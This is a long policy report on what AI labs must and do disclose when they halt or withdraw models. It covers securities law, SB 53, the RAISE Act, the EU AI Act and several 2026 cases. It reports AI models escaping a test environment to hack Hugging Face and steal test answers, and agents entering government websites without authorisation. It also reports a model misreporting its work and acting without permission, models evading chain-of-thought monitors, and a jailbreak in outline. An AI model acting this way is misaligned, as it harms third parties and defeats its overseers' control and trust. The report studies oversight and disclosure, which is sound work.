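An AI lab whose shares trade publicly may worry that a voluntary halt will lower its share price. The best-known evidence for this concern is Chen, Ganesan and Liu's *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (2009). They studied CPSC recalls from 1996 to 2007 and estimated how much of the change in each company's share price was not explained by the wider market. Companies that responded proactively lost more value than passive ones. The researchers suggested that investors took a quick response as a sign that the company expected large losses.

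Satish Jayachandran and colleagues studied car recalls and found that companies took longer to act when the defect was more severe, according to the University of South Carolina (2017). If other industries behave similarly, investors should worry more about companies that hesitate than about those that recall products quickly.

Later research suggests that acting early may benefit companies in the long run. Yan Liu and Venkatesh Shankar studied car recalls from 2005 to 2015, according to Texas A&M University's *Crisis Management Strategies And The Long-Term Effects Of Product Recalls* (2017). They found that recalls kept hurting shareholders' returns over time, but less so when the company had started the recall voluntarily and worked to remedy the problem. The Marketing Science Institute's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value* reports a sample of 280 recalls.

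Yun (2014), in *Essays on Product Recalls, New Product Preannouncements, and Shareholder Value*, reported the same contrast between short-term losses and long-term gains. Liu and Shankar supervised that dissertation, so it is not independent confirmation. Some other research has found no clear difference between proactive and passive recalls, and research on recalls in China has found larger losses after passive ones.

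These findings do not necessarily contradict one another, because a share price can fall on the day of an announcement and recover over the following years. The researchers also compared different things. A company can start a recall voluntarily, without an order from a regulator, and still have delayed for months. The evidence is too mixed to promise a lab that caution will benefit it financially, but it gives directors a reason not to judge a halt by the first day's trading.

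*Hiding in the Herd* found that car recalls come in clusters, and that the company that leads a cluster suffers a larger stock market penalty than those that follow. The leader's penalty grew with the time since the last cluster. A lab that has found a danger might therefore be tempted to wait for a competitor to halt first.

Managers may also suppress a voluntary recall because they fear looking incompetent and damaging their careers, according to a review of recall research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024). This is a good argument for giving the decision to directors or trustees who did not build the product and whose pay does not depend on its launch.

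### Where the comparison with recalls fails

A recall notice is mainly meant to get owners to act. They already have the dangerous product, so the company has to identify it even if this gives attackers a hint. When a lab halts a model it has never released, nobody outside the lab needs to do anything. The lab still owes people an explanation for other reasons, but it can be vaguer about the danger without leaving anyone at risk from the model.

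The lab may also have no remedy to offer. Peloton could promise a refund and Abbott a three-minute update, but a lab that has just found a dangerous ability in a model may not know how to remove it, or whether it can. In that case, the lab can only use the remedy section of its notice to say when it will next report.

Outsiders can also check a recall more easily than a lab's safety decision. Miller and Valasek could test a Jeep because they could buy one, and parents could see what the Tread+ had done to their children. Only the lab and the few people it gives access to can test an unreleased model, so the kind of notice that convinces people about a treadmill may look like an unsupported assertion when it comes from a lab.

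The comparison is closest for a model that people already use. If the model runs on the lab's servers, the lab can shut off access as quickly as Sprint blocked the port, then tell customers what to use instead. If people have downloaded the model, the lab cannot switch off their copies and may not know who has them. A public warning would reach some users who want to protect themselves, but everyone who kept a copy would also learn from it what the model can do.

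## What must companies disclose by law, and what may they withhold?

Recall law requires companies to warn people about products they already own, but no comparable rule covers an AI lab that halts a model before releasing it. The main disclosure laws apply instead to events that may accompany a halt, such as a cyberattack, a director's resignation or an injury, and each lets the company withhold some information.

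### Cyberattacks on listed companies

Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges announce important events on Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has required companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it. The deadline is counted from that decision, so a company could gain time by putting it off. The law firm Skadden (2023) notes that companies must therefore decide "without unreasonable delay".

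The company has to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business, but it does not have to explain how the attack worked. Guidance from the Department of Justice (2023) quotes an instruction that lets companies omit "specific or technical information" about their defences, weaknesses or planned response if the detail would hinder fixing the problem. The instruction does not mention details that would endanger anyone else, but investors rarely need those to judge a company's losses.

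A company can also delay the whole filing if the US Attorney General determines that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add up to 30 more, and then up to 60 more in extraordinary cases that threaten national security. According to the securities lawyer Lynn (2023), the SEC has to grant any delay beyond that. Requesting a delay does not extend the deadline. According to an SEC staff answer reproduced by PwC, the Attorney General must notify the SEC in writing before the filing is due, so a company should prepare the filing while it waits.

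AT&T used this power in 2024. In April it learned that hackers had copied call and text records for nearly all of its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T disclosed both the theft and the delays in July.

Item 1.05 would probably apply if thieves copied a listed lab's model. It would not apply to a frightening test result, because the SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence that endangers the company's systems or the information in them. A model that broke out of its test environment is a harder case, but the lab might have to file if the consequences were material, because the definition does not require an outside attacker.

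### Directors who resign and executives who are fired

Item 5.02 of the same form covers departures, which companies must also report within four business days. It requires the most explanation when a director resigns because of a disagreement with the company over its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows about the disagreement. The company must then briefly describe the dispute, publish any letter the director wrote about it, and show the director its account. If the director replies, the company must publish the reply within two business days of receiving it. The same rules apply when a company removes a director for cause.

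When a listed company's board dismisses its chief executive, the company has to report only the fact and the date. If OpenAI had been listed when its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it could have met this requirement in one sentence. Altman was also a director, so OpenAI would have had to explain more fully if his removal from the board counted as "for cause".

Item 5.02 gives an outvoted director leverage. If a director of a listed lab thinks a model is too dangerous to release but loses the vote, the director can resign and write a letter that the company must publish. The rule has no exception for hazardous details, so the director should leave them out. Otherwise the company would have to ask the SEC to keep part of the letter confidential.

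But the rule doesn't cover many of the people who matter to a lab's safety. It covers a head of safety only if the company names that person among its top executives, and it doesn't cover the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because they are not directors. A director who wants to avoid a fight can also leave quietly and cite other commitments.

### What changes when a lab sells shares to the public

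Anthropic became subject to these rules when it listed in November 2026. OpenAI was at an earlier stage in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

Federal law does not require a listed company to publish every material fact immediately. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires prompt disclosure of material news, but a company can withhold the news if it can keep the matter confidential and publication would harm its legitimate business aims. The company must still answer the exchange's questions.

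Once the company speaks, it must not mislead investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, but a half-truth can. A lab that blamed a halt on "routine maintenance" would therefore take a greater legal risk than one that announced a safety halt and declined to describe the finding behind it.

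A listed lab must also be careful about whom it tells first, because the SEC's Regulation FD bars companies from giving material news to selected investors unless those investors have agreed to keep it confidential. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. If Anthropic needed to warn them about a halt before telling the public, it would be safest to have a confidentiality agreement already in place.

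### California's SB 53

California passed the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

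The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires most public disclosures only when a developer releases a model. A large developer must then publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to if it holds the model back. It must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. State officials may therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model before the public does.

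Developers must also tell the Office about a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

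This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The standard report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the lab was using the model internally.

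#### Redactions in California

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it has to publish when this is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The law does not list avoiding embarrassment or the risk of losing a lawsuit as grounds for redaction. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

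A lab could satisfy a legal requirement to explain its redactions with a sentence such as "We have removed two paragraphs about a method of attack to protect public safety," which would tell an attacker very little.

The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and this ban matters more for a sudden halt. It applies even when a lab has no obligation to speak. A lab that invented a harmless reason for halting a dangerous model could break the law, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

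### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face attack

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident. Nobody was hurt, which ruled out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth kind must meet several conditions at once.

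The models had stolen the answers to their test, but it was unclear from public accounts whether they had deceived OpenAI by trying to hide the theft. The researchers had designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, so an attack on a real company was arguably outside what the test was meant to provoke. The hardest condition to establish was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the attack had caused limited financial damage.

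California officials reached a similar conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that these did not trigger the law either. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

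Arnold and Llerena note that a lab often cannot know whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, until someone has investigated. A law that requires reports only after these questions are answered will miss many of the incidents officials most need to examine. Arnold and Llerena would make labs report unexpected behaviour, dangerous abilities and security failures even when nobody has been harmed. If preparing a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, the lab could send a simple notice and provide the details later.

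### New York's faster deadline and the threat of a federal override

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena note that it and a similar Illinois law use California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York also requires the same report as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Companies must send the report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

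New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. A lab that spends two weeks working out whether its model was deceptive could therefore have to report to California first. New York's attorney general can enforce the state's law, but private citizens cannot sue under it, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

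The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws, but Congress had not passed a statute to do so by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the attempts. A December 2025 executive order required the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules. Neither action repealed SB 53, so labs must still follow it.

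Congress could change this with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules. Incident reports would go to a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026).

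Some hazardous details would be better reported to a single federal office than to several state offices. States often lack the expertise to assess a threat to national security, and each additional copy of a report is another chance for a leak. But if Congress removed the state reporting requirements and a court then struck down the federal ones, labs might not have to report to anyone.

### The European Union

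Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

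The Act does not say how many days "undue delay" allows. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
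| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The first report can be brief, but the company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. By the final report, it should have explained the chain of events, the harm, the cause and its response. These requirements are much more extensive than California's.

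None of these reports has to be public, and Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The code calls for companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks. Companies can leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office receives the full versions, except for anything that national security laws require companies to remove.

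The code is better suited than SB 53 to an incident like the Hugging Face attack because it has a category for cybersecurity breaches. But the Act exempts research and testing on models that a company has not yet put on the market. A lab could argue that this exemption covers an escape during an internal test, even when the damage occurs outside the lab.

### How the nuclear regulator reports a security problem

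AI labs and their regulators could copy a compromise from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects the guards, barriers and computer systems that protect nuclear power plants. In 2004 the NRC stopped publishing the results because attackers could use them to choose a target. It later began publishing the cover letters of the inspection reports while keeping the reports secret.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades its inspection findings at nuclear plants green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. For a security problem, the public letter usually reveals only whether the finding was green or "greater than green". The plant's neighbours can learn that inspectors found something more than minor, but not whether it concerned a fence or a computer. The plant must correct the weakness or add temporary protection before the inspectors leave, so there should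 be little left to exploit when the letter appears.

The NRC reveals more when the information is already public. In 2007 a television station obtained video of guards asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC's public letter to the operator, Exelon, in early 2008 gave the exact grade, white, and described the problem as inattentive guards. The news had already exposed the sleeping guards, so a vaguer letter would not have kept the problem secret.

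A grade without details is credible at a nuclear plant because the regulator assigns it. If an AI lab announced that it had found a "greater than green" problem in its own model, outsiders would have to trust the lab's own inspectors and scale. An independent reviewer could give the lab's grade some of the same credibility. The scale also has to be public before the problem arises, or the lab could pick whichever colour suited it.

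### How informative are the disclosures?

The first filings under Item 1.05 often contained less information than the SEC had hoped. Some companies filed before deciding whether an incident was material, or after deciding that it was not. The head of the SEC division that reviews filings urged companies to use Item 8.01 for such reports instead, so that investors would not mistake every report for a serious one (Gerding, 2024). Companies that did so still had to decide promptly whether the incident was material.

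SEC staff then reviewed Item 1.05 filings between May and July 2024 and sent 14 comment letters, according to the law firm Debevoise (2025). The letters asked, among other things, why companies had used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. Debevoise also describes an amendment that V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, filed a month after an attack. The amendment gave more information about the incident's scope and nature but reported no additional material effects. A second filing can add facts the company did not have at first, though the financial picture may hardly change.

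Vague filings can also break the law. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies a total of about $7 million for playing down breaches linked to the SolarWinds hack, a large Russian spying operation. Unisys, for example, had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew intruders had already been in its systems. Two of the five commissioners objected that the agency was second-guessing the companies and demanding immaterial details. Their objection shows how hard it can be to decide when an omission becomes misleading, even when the details aren't hazardous.

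There is less evidence about AI disclosures, and it mostly concerns safety frameworks, which SB 53 has turned from voluntary promises into binding commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They also calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by combining the best practices already in use at its competitors. The difficulty of the problem and the need for secrecy therefore cannot fully explain the low scores. SB 53 should make it harder for companies to weaken their commitments silently, because large developers must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

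In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had disputed an earlier complaint about a different model. When Fortune (2026) asked California's attorney general about that earlier complaint, the office would not say whether it was investigating. The public may therefore struggle to find out whether anyone is enforcing the disclosure rules.

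Outsiders cannot yet judge the incident reports either. California exempts them from its public records law, and the first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will contain only anonymised and combined information. If labs have reported very few incidents, the Office may have to choose between a summary too vague to be useful and one that lets readers guess which lab was involved.

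### Do regulators see what the public cannot?

Critics can fairly complain that these exceptions are broad enough to defeat the disclosure requirement. "Public safety" and "trade secrets" could cover almost anything interesting about an advanced model, and the lab decides what to cut. The usual reply is that secrecy from the public does no great harm if a regulator has the full text, but a regulator has it under only some of these laws.

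| Disclosure | What the public may not see | Does a regulator automatically get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05 filing | Technical details of a cyberattack | No |
| Item 5.02 filing | Reasons for dismissing an executive | No |
| Documents published under SB 53 | Redacted passages | No, but the lab must keep them for five years |
| Incident reports under SB 53 | The whole report | Yes, but the report can be very short |
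| Reports under the EU code | Incident reports and full model reports | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| NRC security inspection | The content of the finding | Yes, because its own inspectors wrote it |

The reply is strongest for the NRC, whose inspectors see the problem for themselves, and fairly strong for the EU. It is weaker than it sounds in California, where a lab only has to store the text it redacts, and officials would need a reason to ask for it. Still, the duty to keep that text gives a lab a reason to describe its redactions honestly, because investigators could read the original within five years.

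Officials may also receive the full text without understanding it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, defends SB 53's basic approach, in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies verify it. But it concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the contributors have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, though the report's recommendations would increase scrutiny of both companies.

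In California, narrow rules about when labs must report have so far been a bigger problem than broad exceptions for what they may withhold. State officials did not think OpenAI owed them a report on the Hugging Face attack, so there was no report to redact. Letting labs withhold less would not have changed that. Requiring labs to file a confidential report whenever they halt a model over a catastrophic risk would inform officials while keeping the details from attackers.

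A lab could voluntarily report an incident that falls outside SB 53's definition, and announce that it had done so. It should first ask how the Office of Emergency Services would protect the report, because SB 53's exemption from public records requests covers reports submitted under the law and may not cover a voluntary one.

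## What did AI labs say when they delayed or withdrew models in 2026?

The law rarely required Anthropic or OpenAI to explain publicly why they held back models in 2026, so the companies mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August because of the model's hacking ability, then released it on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

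| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Astra, August and September | GPT-6.1 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Give access to just over 50 organisations | Switch both models off for everyone | Pause work that did not meet new security rules; delay release | Cancel the planned October release |
| Stated reason | Exceptional hacking ability | A government order, apparently about a way around Fable's safeguards | Possible, later confirmed, "critical" hacking ability | Deception and exceeding authorised tasks |
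| Threshold named | None | None | Yes, with its full definition | None, only a "bar" |
| Evidence given | Repaired flaws, test scores, a system card | One demonstration, described by Anthropic; later, comparisons with other models | At first, only that tests had taken place; later, scores and a count of new flaws | Test results described in words |
| What was withheld | Details of unrepaired flaws | The government's exact concern | Names of the browser and operating system, and how the attacks worked | Detailed results, as far as press reports show |
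| Condition for resuming | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | None at first; in the end, a new filter and the government's approval | Stronger security and safeguards | None, because OpenAI moved on to later models |
| Who heard first | Partners, weeks earlier | Anthropic, from the government | The US government and Axios | The Wall Street Journal |

### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

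Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

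To support its claims, Anthropic described three flaws that developers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. These examples showed experts what the model could do, and attackers could use them only against machines without the fixes. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only hash commitments, short codes that will let it prove later that it has not changed its secret descriptions of them. It also published a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first for a model it was not selling.

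Anthropic was less precise about its rule. It named no capability threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether it would also restrict a slightly weaker model. It said a wider release would require safeguards against the most dangerous outputs, but did not say how well they had to work. In a later update, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. By 9 June, it considered its safeguards good enough to release Fable 5.

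Some outsiders found the restriction reasonable, including the software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. Governments were more alarmed than many security professionals. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and the White House considered rules for releasing new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but saw a large "communication gap between practitioners and policymakers".

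Part of that gap probably came from the headline number, since thousands of unknown flaws sound terrifying to a finance minister. But one researcher with early access told reporters that for months or even years, AI had been finding more flaws than people could handle, and that the hard part was checking and repairing them. Anthropic could have safely said how many of the flaws an attacker could realistically exploit, or how long the repairs would take.

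Thieves could also learn from the announcement that Anthropic had something worth stealing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* made this point and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said that a private company now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known software project. Anthropic could hardly have avoided this risk, since it needed dozens of organisations to use the model and could not have kept its existence secret for long.

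The restriction could only give defenders a head start. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interpreted a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as showing that by late June the agencies believed nobody could still limit such abilities to well-meaning users.

### The government orders a withdrawal

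Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic gave the time the order arrived (5:21pm), reassured customers that other models still worked, apologised, and promised more details within 24 hours.

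Anthropic could not give the government's reasons, because the letter did not specify the national security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. People who wanted to understand the order therefore had to rely on a company that was trying to get it lifted.

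Anthropic described the suspected jailbreak in general terms, saying that someone had asked the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. A lab should normally keep a working jailbreak secret until it has blocked the technique. But Anthropic was switching the models off, so readers could not try the technique on them, and it said other models would do the same work without a jailbreak. Sprint's block on the Jeep attack had similarly made that attack safer to discuss.

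Anthropic gave a fuller explanation when the government lifted the order on 30 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. CyberScoop reported that Amazon's findings had alarmed the administration.

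Anthropic still trained a new filter with the government's help. The filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic said government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. It also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

This account let Anthropic say that the jailbreak was minor and let the government say that its order had produced a fix and new commitments, so both could claim to have been right. Outsiders still could not tell whether the withdrawal had prevented any harm. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

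An agreed scale might have helped the government explain itself without revealing the jailbreak. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others can find or obtain it.

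With such a scale, officials could have published a score, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its grades, and let Anthropic dispute it.

### OpenAI slows Astra

OpenAI published its first statement about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August. The statement reports that the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in the model. It quotes OpenAI's definition, under which a model is critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

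OpenAI listed new precautions, such as isolated test environments and closer monitoring, and said it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet follow them. It also said that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, which prevented a predictable false rumour. It gave no test scores or release date.

The phrase "we cannot rule out" was a good choice. It made clear that the tests were unfinished, and it let OpenAI act early without claiming to have proved the danger. The definition showed readers what kind of ability OpenAI was worried about. An attacker would learn only that such a model might exist.

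OpenAI gave the story of Astra's delay to Axios first. A White House official said the company had also voluntarily told the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had hinted at the delay when he told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

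OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave more details of the slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not previously covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The admission was embarrassing, but it was safe to publish once the company had changed its monitoring.

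#### What the September statement added

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical threshold and finally gave evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from publicly known flaws. In another test, it found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI was reporting both to the software's maintainers. Experts also watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

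This was much more persuasive than the August statement, and most of it was safe to publish, because a score on known flaws doesn't reveal new ones and saying that there are two doesn't reveal where they are. OpenAI did not name the browser or operating system that the experts had tested, or explain how the attacks worked. It also reported progress on its conditions for resuming. It had restarted its large training run on 28 August under new security rules, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

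OpenAI was less careful about the two flaws. Astra had found them during a test built from recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. OpenAI named V8 when it described the test, so a reader could guess that the new flaws were in or near V8. The hint probably helped attackers little, because they already study V8 closely, but OpenAI could have left it out without weakening its case.

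The statement also included results from tests designed to get around the models' restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker can learn from this that roughly one request in twelve got past Astra's refusals. However, OpenAI runs other filters, and customers needed some evidence that the model had become safer.

The most important omission concerned monitoring rather than hacking. OpenAI presented monitoring of Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, as one of its protections. Two days later, when OpenAI released the model, its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor and could sometimes avoid detection when researchers told it to commit certain kinds of sabotage.

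The statement of 1 September had promised transparency about the remaining risks, so it should have mentioned this one. The general fact would have helped attackers little, and OpenAI was about to publish it anyway. It became one of the main controversies of the launch, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026).

#### Reactions to the slowdown

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, welcomed OpenAI's pause. According to Axios, she thinks labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because someone makes them. Axios also noted that Anthropic had argued, in a 186-page report published days before OpenAI's 18 August statement, that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in the report.

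Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading lab to publicly slow a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on.

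Customers complained mainly about the release of Astra, which OpenAI gave to selected organisations first while many paying subscribers waited. ZURB reported that Altman apologised for a "messy rollout" but gave no firm date for full access.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, because it did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

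OpenAI could give these reasons freely because they described faults in the model, not a method an attacker could use. A criminal gains nothing from learning that an unreleased model sometimes misreports its work, so a committee could not have completed the first part of Navaie's form. Defenders could use the information as a reminder to check what their own AI agents claim to have done.

Publishing some related details might still have been dangerous. If the model had entered poorly protected services, naming them could have attracted intruders. Listing the deceptions that OpenAI's monitors had missed could have helped someone train a model to evade the monitors.

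Test scores would have avoided that problem, but Beaumont's account of Jain's statement contains none, only her judgement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had published results from a similar test, which gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An equivalent figure for GPT-6.1 would have shown how far it fell short.

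OpenAI was similarly vague about the training pause it had announced the week before, after its agents entered government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted by Beaumont, but outsiders could not check whether it had met that condition. A list of the safeguards it still needed would have been more useful.

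News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided to do with GPT-6.1. The Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release, Beaumont called it a delay, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) used wording that could mean either. Gangwar (2026) turned Jain's careful description into a much harsher headline, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI confirmed the decision to reporters, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), but it could have prevented some of the confusion by saying clearly that it would never release this version.

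AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The timing was also awkward because the company would normally want to talk about new products there. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, so at least some staff already knew the reasons.

### Were the warnings advertising?

Altman shared Marcus's view that Anthropic had used the danger of Mythos for publicity. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that in April he called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then telling them, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million".

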